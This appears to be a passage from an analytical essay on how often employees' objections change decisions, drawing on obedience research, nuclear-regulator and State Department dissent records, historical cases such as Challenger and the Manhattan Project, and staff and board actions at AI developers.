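The gap between predicted and actual behavior was again very large. Part of it may come from the method, because asking "What would you do?" hints that something is wrong. Some students may also have obeyed because they liked the experimenter and wanted to help him. Two of the three original researchers ran the replication, so it isn't an independent check.

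The two students who worked for the experimenters and refused to write the message made far more difference than anything else. Two of the people who sat with them and also refused said afterwards that they would otherwise have written it. Just hearing about an earlier refusal had no reliable effect. So whether an employee objects may depend heavily on whether someone beside her objects first. If she objects first, she may make it easier for others to follow, and her counterfactual influence could then be larger than the strength of her argument would justify. But nobody in Palermo sat with one person who refused and several who obeyed, which is the situation a lone objector's colleagues would face.

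People don't always obey. In *Defying unjust authority* (Bocchiaro and Zimbardo, 2010), participants were told to make increasingly hostile comments to someone who kept failing at a task, and only 30% obeyed throughout. Refusing may have been easier because the victim was one identifiable person and the cruelty grew step by step. The employee's case is probably closer to the recruiting message, because a dangerous model would mostly harm people she has never met.

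People can also badly misjudge whether others will object. In Stanley Milgram's obedience experiments in the 1960s, psychiatric experts predicted that about 1% of participants would give what they believed was the maximum electric shock, but 65% did. Dunning recommends predicting one's own behavior by asking what others would do. This works well for predicting whether people will buy daffodils for charity, but it may be too optimistic when someone in authority is giving instructions.

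Research on whistleblowing shows a similar gap between what people say they would do and what they do. *Whistleblowing Paradigms* (Fischer and Gollwitzer, 2023) compared eight studies, two for each of four methods. More than 60% of people said they would report wrongdoing in an imagined case, but fewer than 40% reported it in staged situations or in games with real money. The methods differ in other ways, so the comparison is rough.

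The students in Palermo had little to lose, because they had already received their €4 and could keep it if they left. An employee may be risking her job, and she has colleagues she doesn't want to let down. Dungan, Waytz and Young (2015) describe whistleblowing as a trade-off between fairness and loyalty, and someone who admires her team will feel more loyalty to it than a student does to a stranger in a laboratory. But an employee may have weeks to think, while the students had two minutes alone, and she can look for allies before the meeting. According to The Psychologist, researchers who studied reporting at work suggested that organizations teach staff what counts as enough evidence, stop colleagues from dismissing one another's concerns, and persuade staff that they have leverage.

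### The effectiveness trap

An employee who keeps quiet usually thinks she is saving her influence for something more important rather than giving up. James Thomson called this the "effectiveness" trap in *How Could Vietnam Happen?* (1968). He had worked on East Asia at the State Department and the White House from 1961 to 1966, and wanted to explain how able and decent officials had led the United States into a disastrous war.

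Officials valued their effectiveness above everything else, he wrote, and one of the worst things a colleague could whisper about them was that they were becoming less effective. They therefore gave way on one issue so that people would listen to them on the next. Rich and famous men near the end of their careers did this as much as junior staff did. Resigning looked even worse than objecting, because it meant giving up the small chance of preventing a few bad things by staying.

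Someone who plans to object can keep putting it off because each decision to wait can be reasonable. Suppose an employee has enough standing for one serious objection, and it would have a 10% chance of stopping this month's launch. By the next launch she will know more people, and her chance will be 12%. The two launches are equally dangerous, so she waits. At the next one, she expects a 14% chance at the launch after that, so she waits again. As long as she expects her standing to keep growing, waiting looks better every time. After ten launches she has not objected once, though she never decided to stay silent for good.

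She has been assuming that she will object next time, but the executive who listens to her may leave by then, or she may wait again for the same reasons. If her objection has a 10% chance of stopping the launch now and a 12% chance next time, waiting is better only if she is more than 83% likely to object next time (10 ÷ 12 ≈ 0.83). If she is only 23% likely to object, which is the share of Dutch students who defied the researcher, her chance of stopping the next launch is under 3%. A long series of launches would give her more chances to object, but the most important launches might already have happened.

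Waiting can still be right. If the next model will be three times as dangerous, she should save her objection for it if she is at least 28% likely to object then. But if every model is more dangerous than the last, the same argument for waiting will apply next time. In *Exit, Voice and Loyalty*, Hirschman (1970) noticed a similar pattern among members of organizations that do serious harm. The worse things threaten to become, the more these people feel they must stay to prevent the worst.

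### The house critic

Some officials did object, and Thomson describes how the government made them comfortable. Thomson's superior in the White House called him his "favorite dove", which gave him a feeling of dignity and acceptance. George Ball, a senior official at the State Department, became the in-house devil's advocate on Vietnam. From time to time his colleagues asked him to make his case, and then the escalation continued. Thomson assumed that Ball felt he had fought for what was right, while the others felt they had given the opposing view a full hearing. President Johnson is said to have greeted another doubter, Bill Moyers, as "Mr. Stop-the-Bombing".

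Hirschman, who used Thomson's account, added that a dissenter with an official role becomes predictable. If everyone knows before the meeting that Ball will oppose more bombing, they learn nothing new about this particular plan from his opposition and can discount it. By becoming a member of the team, he has also given up in advance his strongest weapon, the threat to resign in protest.

A head of safety who objects to every launch could end up in the same position. Her objections would be more informative if she sometimes said a model was safe enough to release, and if her colleagues didn't know beforehand whether she would object.

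The government also used its doubters to calm its critics. One of Thomson's senior colleagues, who doubted the war, spent three-quarters of his working days on public relations about Vietnam, including long meetings with Quakers, clergymen and academics. Thomson had to write a White House pamphlet called *Why Vietnam*, and he fought unsuccessfully to put a question mark after the title. Safety staff at an AI developer could do similar work without intending to, since their presence reassures outsiders whether or not the company takes their advice.

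Thomson's evidence is one insider's memory of one government, and he admits he can't say what would have happened without the dissenters. The war might have escalated faster if Ball had kept silent or left earlier.

### Leaving

Hirschman distinguished two responses to an organization one objects to. Voice means trying to change it from within, and exit means leaving. The possibility of exit can strengthen voice, because an executive who wants to keep a good researcher has more reason to listen to her if he thinks she might leave. Some scholars have concluded that people's power comes entirely from being able to leave easily. Schoppa, in *Taking Voice Seriously*, disagrees, arguing that people who can't easily leave are more likely to organize and speak up.

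Officials who leave rarely say much about why. For their book *Resignation in Protest* (1975), Edward Weisband and Thomas Franck studied senior American officials who resigned between 1900 and 1970, and found that fewer than one in ten protested publicly. Many of the others did not disagree with the government's policy, so the figure doesn't mean that nine out of ten dissenters left quietly. The figure also leaves out officials who disagreed and stayed.

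Thomson thought American officials were especially reluctant to resign because they had no seat in a parliament to go back to. That obstacle is probably smaller for AI researchers, who have plenty of other places to work. Some, such as Coxon and Benton, publicly criticized the industry when they left. A public resignation is therefore a realistic option for AI researchers, whether or not it achieves anything.

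People who do leave may take a long time to do so. Adelman recounts in *Listen Closely* that James Mattis served as Donald Trump's defense secretary for two years despite profound disagreements over foreign policy that eventually led him to resign. An employee who correctly predicts that she would leave could still misjudge when. Two years is enough time for an AI developer to build the model she was worried about.

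### Changing one's mind without noticing

Both forecasts also assume that the employee will keep caring about the same things. Some experts consulted by 80,000 Hours warned that people should always assume their surroundings affect them psychologically. An employee could come to think safety matters much less just because the people around her think so, without hearing any argument she would accept today. 80,000 Hours was less worried about this because it believed the companies themselves were becoming more concerned about the risks. It still advised employees to spend time with people outside who share their values, and to avoid depending on the job so much that they couldn't leave.

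Mrinank Sharma led a safety team at Anthropic until February 2026. In a farewell post, he wrote that he had repeatedly seen, both in himself and in the company, how hard it is to let one's values govern one's actions, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic's head of Safeguards Research warns of declining company values on departure*.

Shaya Zarkesh joined Anthropic in October 2024 and came to lead a team that built its research infrastructure. He quit about three months before publishing *A Letter to My Former Colleagues* in November 2026, partly because he was no longer confident that the company's existence made the world better. He had taken pride in his work and found it deeply unsettling to think that it might have done harm. He had doubts while he worked there, but he wrote, "I didn't fully appreciate the extent of my own motivated reasoning until I left" (Zarkesh, 2026). He thinks such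 biases are particularly hard to notice among intelligent, well-meaning colleagues who share them.

He also describes how a belief in one's own good influence can be self-reinforcing. If Anthropic is more likely than its rivals to do good, there is an altruistic case for keeping it ahead, which makes it easier to compromise on safety to stay there. The case depends on distrusting the rivals, so Anthropic's staff have a reason to think badly of them. Anyone who came to trust the rivals more would feel less comfortable about her own work. The same could happen to an individual who justifies her job by what a less careful replacement would do.

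Zarkesh credits the company with valuable alignment research and real sacrifices, including delaying its next large training run. His doubts began while he still worked there, so his surroundings didn't prevent him from questioning the company or leaving it. But as he now sees it, they seem to have kept him from noticing how distorted his reasoning had become.

But Zarkesh has new surroundings now. He spent the three months after leaving in hundreds of conversations with people at other developers, people in AI safety and journalists covering the industry. If colleagues can change someone's mind without a good argument, so can these people. New surroundings also affected Thomson. After returning to teach at Harvard, he was shocked to realize that his students might be among the numbers on the war planners' charts. He could no longer think of the war in the abstract, though he had learned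 no new fact about it. His change of view looks like a gain in understanding, and Zarkesh's may well be one too, but the fact that they had left doesn't prove it.

An employee's views may also change because she has learned something, such as that a danger she feared has a good solution, or that the executives had better reasons for a decision than outsiders knew. One test, suggested by 80,000 Hours' warning, is whether she can name the evidence that changed her mind and would have accepted it before she joined. This test can fail if her views change in small steps. In Zarkesh's account, Anthropic was at first unsure whether to do research on making models more capable, then planned to stay near the frontier without speeding it up, and later came to think it desirable to push the frontier forward. An employee could find a decent argument for each step and end up defending a policy she would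 have refused to work under at the start. To notice this, she would need to compare her views with the ones she arrived with, and a note written when she joined will be more reliable than her memory.

Staying silent is also sometimes a good tactic. 80,000 Hours advises employees to spend almost all their working time doing their jobs well, because people usually take criticism far more seriously from a high performer, and a clumsy objection can make the case for caution look weak. A new researcher who fights over a minor wording change may deserve to be ignored. But the officials in Thomson's account reasoned the same way, and someone caught in the trap could follow this advice for years without objecting. If she is really waiting for a better moment, she should be able to say which decision she is saving her objection for, and roughly when the company will make it.

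## How often insiders changed course in other organizations

An employee who saves her objection for a better moment is betting that it will work when she makes it. To judge that bet, she would want to know how often similar objections have worked elsewhere, but few organizations have kept records of this. Some of the best records come from the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), which licenses and inspects nuclear power plants and handles at most about ten formal objections a year.

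### What a base rate needs

A usable base rate requires a list of every attempt and a definition of success chosen before anyone looks at the results. Failed attempts are the most likely to be missing from the list, so someone has to check that they are included.

Suppose a company's staff raise 100 objections in a year and ten succeed. People talk about all ten for years, but only 15 of the 90 failures leave any trace. A researcher who collects the cases later will find 25 and conclude that 40% of objections succeed, when the true figure is 10%.

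Missing records can also make objections look less effective than they are. Suppose managers accept 300 of 1,000 objections in ordinary conversation, and nobody writes these down. Of the 700 they reject, 20 go to a formal panel, which upholds two. The success rate in the formal record is 10%, but 302 of the 1,000 objections succeeded, about 30%.

Hughes (2011), in *Do 70 per cent of all organizational change initiatives really fail?*, concluded that no valid and reliable evidence supports the best-known statistic about organizational change, the 70% failure rate that management writers often repeat. Hughes examined five publications that gave this figure. One early version, in Michael Hammer and James Champy's 1993 book *Reengineering the Corporation*, was a range of 50% to 70%, which Hammer and Champy called an unscientific estimate. People who repeat the number today usually leave out the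 range and the fact that the estimate was unscientific.

A safety researcher could learn little about her own chances even from a sound version of the figure. It concerns programs that executives usually start themselves, and she would be trying to stop something they want.

### Formal objections at the nuclear regulator

The NRC has had a formal process for dissent since about 1980, according to *Special Review Group Response to the Differing Professional Opinion/Differing Professional View Review* (2002), the transcript of an NRC public meeting. Reviewers asked other federal agencies about their dissent processes and found that most had none, though one reviewer said the group had often struggled to find the right person to ask.

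An employee who disagrees with a position the agency has already adopted can file a "differing professional opinion". Until 2004, she first had to file a "differing professional view", which was meant to be less formal. Under the rules of that time, a panel of three considered her case and made a recommendation, and a senior manager decided. Managers chose two of the panel's members, and the third came from a list she proposed. An employee who disagrees with a draft she has worked on can use non-concurrence, in which her written objection goes with the draft to the person who signs it.

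The fullest count comes from NRC's *Differing Professional Views or Opinions* (2002). A panel of five managers and a union representative reviewed the case files for all 47 filings processed since 1994. To find employees who deserved recognition, the panel looked for filings that had made a significant contribution to the agency or to public safety. It picked 16 and later dropped three, leaving 13 of 47, or 28%.

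The panel recommended special awards for two of the 13 filers and reported that both filings had led to changed and improved regulatory decisions. So at least 4% of the 47 filings changed a decision. The true share could be higher, because six others had already received recognition and the panel didn't describe in its report what their filings achieved. Another five were to get letters of commendation for contributing to agency programs. But counting all 13, or 28% of filings, would probably overestimate the share that changed decisions, because the panel also considered how important the issue was and how well the employee had argued it.

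The 47 filings probably covered fewer than 47 separate disputes. Eight were opinions, which an employee could file only after filing a view and being dissatisfied with the result, so up to eight disputes may be counted twice.

The list may also have been incomplete. Two years earlier, the NRC Office of the Inspector General's *Review of NRC's Differing Professional View/Differing Professional Opinion Program* (2000) had found that the agency's list of opinions was inaccurate and omitted those that closed before going through the whole process. Only three offices kept a count of the views they received, and one headquarters office couldn't account for any files from before 1998. One employee never filed because his supervisor refused him the time to write his view.

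The audit also found apparent successes that had led to no change. In one case, a panel rejected an employee's technical argument but found flaws in the program he had criticized and recommended improvements. The office director agreed, but the division director responsible for making the improvements ignored them. In another, the agency had closed an opinion six years earlier and still hadn't decided how to carry out the resolution. A count of accepted recommendations would have included the first case as a procedural change, even though the improvements had not been made.

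The auditors interviewed 27 people who had used the process. Only nine thought it had directly addressed their issue, and 11 of the 21 who gave an opinion on its effectiveness thought it ineffective. Even so, 18 would use it again. Some said they would because the issue mattered or because they wanted it fully considered, and someone can reasonably file for those reasons without expecting to win.

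### What happened to the later opinions

The NRC revised the program in May 2004. According to an NRC blog post, staff filed 28 opinions over roughly the next ten years. The agency decided 24 of them, and a filer withdrew one. The post does not include how many of the 24 decisions changed anything. The agency surveyed the 12 filers who still worked there, and all nine who replied said that managers had heard their views. Seven of the nine said that the process had added value to the final decision.

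The survey missed most of the cases, so the seven out of nine filers who saw added value may not be representative. If each of the nine filed one of the 24 decided opinions, then between seven and 22 of the 24 (29% to 92%) added value in the filer's judgment. Filers who had left the agency weren't surveyed, and they may have been the least satisfied. "Added value" could also mean only that the agency explained the same decision better.

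The first two decisions under the revised program both led to improvements in procedures, according to NRC (2006). One concerned mock attacks that test the security of nuclear plants. The agency had mainly judged the defenders by whether they protected their targets, and it planned to add other ways of assessing their performance. In the other case, the filer argued that staff had not adequately reviewed an analysis of metal fatigue at the Oconee plant. The review panel disagreed with him but recommended that the agency improve its method for judging how serious a problem is and look at the Oconee issue again in a future inspection.

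By the end of 2005, both completed cases had led to a change in procedure, but neither had clearly changed a decision. Two cases are far too few to estimate a rate. Even if only half of all opinions led to better procedures, there would be a one-in-four chance that the first two both did.

The Oconee filer lost his main argument but still improved something. Other filers expose real weaknesses in a decision without reversing it. The Union of Concerned Scientists' *NRC's Decision Making* describes a panel's review of an approval involving a broken emergency generator at a nuclear plant. The panel found that staff had not documented the basis for their decision in several key areas, including why the plant could run without the generator for 21 days. A researcher who counts such findings as successes will get a much higher success rate than one who counts only approvals the agency withdrew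 or altered.

The NRC publishes summaries of its decisions on these opinions, so an outsider could settle on a definition and count the cases that meet it. The agency's internal reviewers had less usable data. In *Differing Views Program Improvement Project*, Harrison (2018) compared more than 400 complaints about the two formal routes with the agency's tracking data, which could confirm only the complaints about delay. In *Audit of NRC's Non-Concurrence Process* (2010), the NRC Office of the Inspector General had already warned that a full assessment would be difficult because staff kept non-concurrence forms inconsistently. The budget for the whole dissent program that year was $3,000, plus the equivalent of one and a half staff.

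Harrison also found that filers mostly worried about whether the process worked, while the managers who decided their cases mostly worried about how much time it took. The people he interviewed largely agreed that the NRC would keep these programs even if they never changed a decision, because it values giving staff a formal hearing. That is a respectable reason to keep the programs, but it means their survival isn't evidence that they influence decisions.

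### Objections that never reach the record

The formal cases leave out most disagreements at the NRC, which makes thousands of decisions a year. As Harrison points out, nobody can measure how often staff raise a differing view and settle it in ordinary discussion. In most cases that reach a panel, managers have already declined to concede, so counting only those cases probably understates how often staff change decisions.

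Fear of reprisal also keeps cases out of the record. Government Executive's *Staffers at Nuclear Regulatory Commission Report Backlash After Dissent* (2014) describes a 2013 survey of staff who had used non-concurrence. Three-quarters reported a poor performance review afterwards, and a quarter thought the agency had passed them over for promotion. The inspector general confirmed several of the claims about performance reviews. Only 32% of them said the agency had fully considered their views before deciding, compared with seven of the nine staff who had filed opinions. The article doesn't give the number of respondents, so the gap between the two groups may be smaller than it looks.

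Lochbaum (2018), in *NRC's Reprisal Study Reveals Safety Agency Has a Chilled Work Environment*, reports that in the NRC's 2016 survey of people who had filed opinions, 100% of respondents said they had suffered for it, though he admits there may have been only one respondent. A much larger 2015 survey of the whole workforce is better evidence, and in it 68% of employees said they could raise any concern without fear of retaliation. The remaining third presumably includes people with objections they never filed, and nobody knows whether those objections were stronger or weaker than the ones on record.

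In March 2026 the NRC changed the program again. It now aims to decide opinions within 11 to 21 business days, down from 135, according to Nuclear News' *NRC rolls out changes to Differing Views Program* (2026). Staff who review a case will work on nothing else until they finish, and they will not re-examine issues the agency has already addressed. A new screening tool will direct more effort to the issues that matter most for safety.

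Faster reviews could make dissent more effective. One filer in the 2000 audit could have expected a ruling nine years late, and a ruling that late can't affect much. But even 21 business days may be too short to check a difficult calculation, and Congress and the White House pushed for the change to speed up licensing. The agency has tried the new process on only two cases, both non-concurrences, which took 7.5 business days on average. These cases show that the agency can decide quickly, but not whether it will change its mind more or less often.

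The NRC's record suggests that between one in 25 and one in four formal objections change an important decision, and that a larger share improve a procedure. Because the NRC exists to protect public safety and its staff have civil-service protection, someone at a company racing its competitors would have reason to start with an estimate near the lower end of that range.

### The State Department's Dissent Channel

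The US State Department created the Dissent Channel in the early 1970s, partly in response to disputes over Vietnam. A diplomat who has failed to change a policy by ordinary means can use it to send a message to the secretary of state's planning staff, who must reply.

*The State Department Dissent Channel*, by Berndt and Holzer, reports 404 messages in the department's retired files. Diplomats sent almost nine a year on average between 1972 and 2017, with a peak of 33 in 1977. Other published totals are much lower and contradict each other. One gives 200 cables by 1991, while another gives only 123 up to 2011. The 404 figure is the most credible because it comes from a department historian and an official who helped run the channel, and it fits the yearly average.

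It is unknown how many of the 404 messages changed a policy. Berndt and Holzer write that messages do have an impact, and that officials have adapted policies, shifted timelines and ordered reviews in response. They add that recent dissents have led to new policies, but those messages are still classified, so nobody outside the government can check. Both writers work for the department, and Holzer was deputy director of the office that handles the messages.

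Most of the diplomats' dissents that became public failed to change policy. In 1971 Archer Blood, the American consul in Dhaka, sent a telegram from his staff that urged the Nixon administration to act against the Pakistani army's killings in what is now Bangladesh, but the policy didn't change. In 2016, 51 diplomats called for military strikes on the Syrian government, and President Obama ordered none. However, diplomats are more likely to leak a message when they are losing the argument, so the public cases may understate how often dissent works.

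Even when a dissent seems to work, it can be hard to tell how much difference it made. On July 13, 2021, 23 staff at the embassy in Kabul warned in a cable that the Afghan government could soon collapse and asked for evacuation flights to begin by August 1. The next day the White House announced flights for Afghans who had worked for the United States. It had already spent weeks planning to relocate them, so the cable can't have been the main reason. The cable might still have sped up the flights, but only the officials involved could say whether it did.

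Berndt and Holzer also argue that some dissents did not change policy at the time but influenced how leaders thought about the problem years later. That may well be true, but by this standard no dissent could be counted as a failure, because it could still have an effect later. Estimating a base rate therefore requires a deadline by which a dissent must have had its effect.

### Whistleblowers

People who report fraud or a breach of safety rules have an advantage over an employee who merely thinks a launch is too risky, because they can point to a rule that somebody broke. In *Effective Whistle-Blowing* (1995), Janet Near and Marcia Miceli defined a report as effective if the wrongdoing stops within a reasonable time, at least partly because of the report. This definition is stricter than most of the measures the NRC and the State Department have used, because it sets a time limit and requires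 judging what would have happened without the report.

The US Merit Systems Protection Board, an agency that hears appeals from federal employees, has surveyed them about wrongdoing several times since 1980. Unlike collections of famous cases, these surveys include people whose reports went nowhere and people who never reported anything. In the early surveys, the most common reason people gave for keeping quiet was that they expected nobody to act on a report. In 2010, about a third of those who thought others had identified them as the source of a report said they then experienced reprisals or threats.

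Surveys are better at measuring reprisals than results. A whistleblower will usually know if her manager punished her, but she may never learn that the agency quietly disciplined someone or ended the practice. If the practice ends, she may not know that an audit was about to expose it anyway. A success rate based on whistleblowers' answers would measure how often they believe they succeeded, and self-serving bias could inflate it.

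Reporting outside the organization may work better than reporting within it. In 1998 Terry Morehead Dworkin and Melissa Baucus compared 33 whistleblowers and found that those who had gone outside tended to have more effect on the organization's practices, but also suffered worse retaliation. Employers had fired all 33, however, so the comparison included no cases in which a manager listened, fixed the problem and kept the employee. Those cases are the strongest evidence for reporting internally.

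### Campaigns by groups of employees

The most encouraging evidence comes from employees who organized. In the 1990s, gay and lesbian staff at many large American companies formed networks and asked for their partners to receive the same health insurance and other benefits as other employees' spouses. Employees at the software company Lotus asked in 1989, and the company agreed in 1991, before almost any other large company had done so.

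The sociologist Nicole Raeburn studied these networks in *Changing Corporate America from Inside Out* (2004), surveying nearly a hundred corporations and interviewing activists and personnel executives. Most of the companies that adopted the benefits early did so after pressure from their own staff, while later adopters often followed their competitors. Her study is stronger than a collection of success stories because it included companies without a network, so she could see whether companies with one were more likely to change.

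The comparison is imperfect because staff may have found it easier to organize at companies that were already sympathetic, which might have adopted the benefits anyway. But the timing supports Raeburn's explanation, since the first companies to act had few competitors to copy.

The campaigns for partner benefits asked for changes that suited the companies. The benefits cost little because few employees claimed them, and offering them helped with recruitment. Managers could also agree without giving up a product or a launch date. Success in these campaigns is therefore weak evidence that staff could win a change that required a major sacrifice from the company.

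In 2018, about 4,000 Google employees signed a letter asking the company to withdraw from Project Maven, a contract to help the US Defense Department use AI to analyze drone footage. About a dozen employees resigned. That June, Google told staff that it would not renew the contract when it expired the following year, though this meant losing revenue. It then published principles under which it would not develop AI for weapons.

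This was a clear decision change, and the staff very probably caused it, since Google had shown no sign of wanting to leave before they protested. It also looked like a course change until February 2025, when Google dropped the pledge on weapons, less than seven years after making it. Meanwhile, the military had continued the project with other contractors. A campaign that changes one company's decision may do little to reduce the danger if another company takes over the work.

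Google's staff also lost a campaign against Project Nimbus, the company's cloud-computing contract with the Israeli government. In 2024 Google fired about 50 people after sit-ins over the contract, which it kept. The success rate is 100% if we count only the Maven campaign and 50% if we add Nimbus. Neither figure is a base rate, because people remember these campaigns for being unusually large or dramatic, and nobody has a list of all the petitions Google's staff have signed.

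### The atomic bomb

Like some people at AI developers, the scientists who built the first atomic bombs feared what their own work would do. Several of them tried to influence how the United States used the bombs.

In June 1945 a committee at the project's Chicago laboratory, chaired by the physicist James Franck, argued against a surprise attack on Japan, warning that it would make a nuclear arms race much harder to avoid. The committee recommended first demonstrating the bomb on a desert or barren island. Franck took its report to Washington on June 12, but the committee that advised the president on the bomb had already recommended on June 1 that he use it against Japan without warning. The advisory committee asked a panel of four leading physicists about a demonstration, and they said they could propose none likely to end the war. The committee then repeated its advice.

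Franck's group got a hearing of sorts, but only after the important meeting. They failed at the third of the five steps from being hired to changing a decision, because they didn't get to the decision while it was still fully open.

The physicist Leo Szilard, who had served on Franck's committee, then organized a petition asking President Truman not to use the bomb unless Japan had learned the detailed terms of surrender and refused them. He and 69 others signed it, and they sent it through official channels in July. General Leslie Groves, the head of the project, kept it until August 1, and Truman almost certainly never saw it. The United States dropped the first bomb on Hiroshima on August 6.

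Szilard had more support than it seemed. When the director of the Chicago laboratory polled 150 of its scientists that July, 72% chose an option that included some kind of demonstration before full use of the weapon. This majority still had no effect, because the people deciding were elsewhere and didn't need the scientists' agreement.

Six years earlier, Szilard had been far more successful. He helped write the letter, signed by Albert Einstein, that alerted President Roosevelt to the possibility of an atomic bomb. The letter's effect is easy to exaggerate, because the committee Roosevelt set up in response moved slowly and British research later did more to get the project going. But the letter did reach the president. It is probably easier to persuade a government to begin something it may want than to hold back after it has spent about two billion dollars.

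Joseph Rotblat joined the Manhattan Project because he feared that Germany would build a bomb first, and he resigned at the end of 1944 after learning that Germany had given up the effort. He is usually described as the only scientist to leave the project on grounds of conscience. The project went on without any visible delay. His resignation couldn't have worked as a protest, because he had agreed to tell his colleagues that he was leaving for personal reasons.

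Rotblat wrote in *Leaving the Bomb Project* (1985) about why others had stayed. Some wanted to see whether the bomb would work and planned to join the debate about its use afterwards. Others feared for their careers. Those who waited to see the bomb work had three weeks to object between the first test and the bombing of Hiroshima.

Some of the scientists had more success after the war. They campaigned against a bill they thought would leave the military with too much control over atomic energy, and in 1946 Congress gave control to a civilian commission instead. By then they could speak openly and had allies in Congress and the press. Rotblat helped found the Pugwash conferences, which brought together scientists from both sides of the Cold War, and he and the conferences shared the Nobel Peace Prize in 1995. None of this counts towards the success rate of objecting from inside, though the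 scientists had their authority because they had once been insiders.

### The Challenger launch

On the evening of January 27, 1986, engineers at Morton Thiokol, the company that made the space shuttle's booster rockets, learned that the next morning's launch would be in freezing weather. They believed cold could stop the rubber seals in the boosters from working. In a conference call with NASA, they recommended against launching below 53°F (12°C), the temperature of the coldest launch so far, and their company backed them.

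NASA officials challenged the recommendation, and Thiokol's managers asked for a break. During the break, one of them told the head of engineering to take off his engineering hat and put on his management hat. Four managers then voted to approve the launch over the engineers' objections. Challenger broke apart 73 seconds into its flight, and all seven people aboard died.

The engineers had therefore persuaded their managers, but only for a few hours. An employee who judged her influence at the moment her company accepted her advice would have recorded a success. The commission that investigated the disaster also found that the officials with final authority over the launch had never heard about the objections.

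One of the engineers, Roger Boisjoly, had achieved a smaller change the year before. In July 1985 he wrote a memo warning that a failure of the seals could cost lives, and the company set up a team to work on the problem. Boisjoly complained that the team lacked the support it needed, and six months after the memo he couldn't stop a launch.

NASA grounded the shuttle only after the disaster had killed seven people. The grounding lasted more than two and a half years, and the engineers' analysis shaped NASA's redesign of the seals.

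People know about this objection because the shuttle exploded. If Thiokol had kept to its first recommendation, NASA would probably have launched a day or more later in warmer weather, and few people outside the company would have heard of Boisjoly. Successful warnings about rare disasters tend to go unnoticed because they result in a delay that may look unnecessary. Well-known disasters are therefore a poor guide to how often engineers stop launches, though useful for learning how objections fail.

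### Comparing the cases

The table is ordered roughly from smaller changes to larger ones. Averaging its rows would be a mistake, because the NRC figures come from a nearly complete list, while the campaigns and disasters were included because they are famous. A row with only one attempt, whether it succeeded or failed, shows that an outcome is possible but gives almost no information about how often it happens.

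| Case | Attempts | Successes | Size of change | Reliability as a base rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NRC opinions closed by the end of 2005 | 2 | 2 | Procedural | Very low: two cases, both described by the agency |
| NRC filings, 1994 to 2002 review | 47 | 13 judged significant | Mixed | Moderate: a panel read every file, but to find people to reward |
| The same NRC filings | 47 | At least 2 | Decision | Moderate as a minimum; the true number may be higher |
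| NRC opinions, 2004 to 2014 | 28 filed, 24 decided | Not reported | Unknown | Good count of attempts, none of successes |
| Dissent Channel messages in retired files | 404 | Unknown | Mostly decision | Low: the government asserts effects but doesn't count them |
| Staff networks seeking partner benefits | Nearly 100 companies studied | Most early adopters had faced staff pressure | Decision | Moderate: includes companies without networks, but the request was cheap |
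| Google staff against Project Maven | 1 campaign | 1 | Decision; the wider pledge lasted under seven years | Very low: famous because it worked |
| Thiokol engineers against the Challenger launch | 1 | 0 | Decision | Very low: famous because it failed |
| Franck Report and Szilard's petition | 2 | 0 | Decision | Very low: overlapping groups, one wartime government |
| Rotblat's departure from the bomb project | 1 | 0 | Course | Very low: one person, who kept his reasons private |

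## What individual staff, safety teams and directors changed at AI developers

Unlike the NRC, AI developers don't publish summaries of their employees' objections. Outsiders learn about attempts to change these companies from resignation posts, leaks, court testimony and the companies' own announcements. In at least ten fairly well-documented cases between 2019 and early 2026, people used their positions at a developer to try to change how it handled safety. They often improved a procedure and sometimes changed a decision, but the companies later reversed or abandoned several of these changes.

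### The staff who founded Anthropic

Dario Amodei led research at OpenAI, including work on GPT-3, so he had far more standing than most employees. He still left at the end of 2020 after disagreements with the company's leaders, and in 2021 he founded Anthropic with his sister Daniela and several former colleagues. Their departure did not visibly make OpenAI more cautious.

Insiders had more effect on the industry's written rules. In September 2023 Anthropic published its Responsible Scaling Policy, which set out levels of dangerous capability and the safeguards a model would need at each. Williams and Freund, in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, count 11 other companies that have since adopted similar frameworks, and report that these frameworks served as a foundation for laws in California, New York and the European Union. Anthropic (2026) claims some credit, noting that OpenAI and Google DeepMind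 followed within months.

The timing may make Anthropic's influence look greater than it was, since OpenAI might have written a safety framework anyway. METR had helped develop the idea and was promoting it to developers. The British government also asked leading companies to publish safety policies before its AI summit in November 2023, and 16 companies promised frameworks of this kind in connection with the next summit, in Seoul.

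The founders also gave OpenAI a new competitor. In 2022 Anthropic had a working version of Claude before OpenAI released ChatGPT, but held it back, partly to avoid starting a race. OpenAI released ChatGPT that November, and the race began anyway. Anthropic released Claude in March 2023 and became one of the leading developers. In 2026 it gave competition as a reason for weakening its safety policy. The founders therefore probably improved the industry's safety rules while intensifying the competition that makes those rules hard to keep. Nobody can say which effect is larger without knowing how OpenAI would have behaved with one fewer rival, or if the founders had stayed.

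### The directors who dismissed Sam Altman

On November 17, 2023, four of the six members of OpenAI's nonprofit board dismissed its chief executive, Sam Altman. The four were Helen Toner, Tasha McCauley, Adam D'Angelo and Ilya Sutskever, who was also the company's chief scientist. Few people inside an AI developer have had as much formal power over it.

McCauley explained her vote in testimony for Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI. According to The Mendocino Voice (2026), she was cautiously optimistic when she joined in 2018, because the nonprofit structure was supposed to resist pressure from investors. But that structure worked only if the company's leaders kept the board informed, and the directors had come to doubt what Altman told them. TechCrunch's *Elon Musk’s lawsuit is putting OpenAI’s safety record under the microscope* lists the deployment of GPT-4 in India among the warning signs.

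Some of the independent directors' evidence was secondhand. Sutskever had written them a 52-page memo accusing Altman of a consistent pattern of lying, and most of its screenshots came from Mira Murati, the chief technology officer. One accusation concerned whether a model called GPT-4 Turbo had to go through the company's safety review. When a lawyer asked Sutskever in 2025 whether Altman had supported or opposed the review, he said he had thought he knew but realized in hindsight that he hadn't. Murati gave firsthand support for the broader complaint, testifying that Altman told one person one thing and another the opposite, according to Khaleej Times' *In OpenAI trial, former technology chief says Altman sowed 'chaos'* (2026).

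The dismissal lasted five days. More than 700 of about 770 employees signed a letter threatening to move to Microsoft unless the board resigned and brought Altman back. Many stood to lose money because a planned sale of employees' shares was at risk. But some signed out of concern for safety. Rosie Campbell, who worked on OpenAI's preparations for advanced AI, feared that she and her colleagues would otherwise end up at Microsoft, which she expected to care even less about safety.

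Executives told the directors that OpenAI would be destroyed if Altman didn't return. Toner answered that this could be consistent with OpenAI's mission, which was to benefit humanity, not to preserve the company. The directors also explored a merger with Anthropic, which initially expressed "excitement" about the idea, according to Drew, in *An OpenAI Founder Discusses Anthropic Merger Talks, Internal Beefs in Deposition*. Either outcome would have changed OpenAI's course, but Altman returned, and Toner, McCauley and Sutskever left the board.

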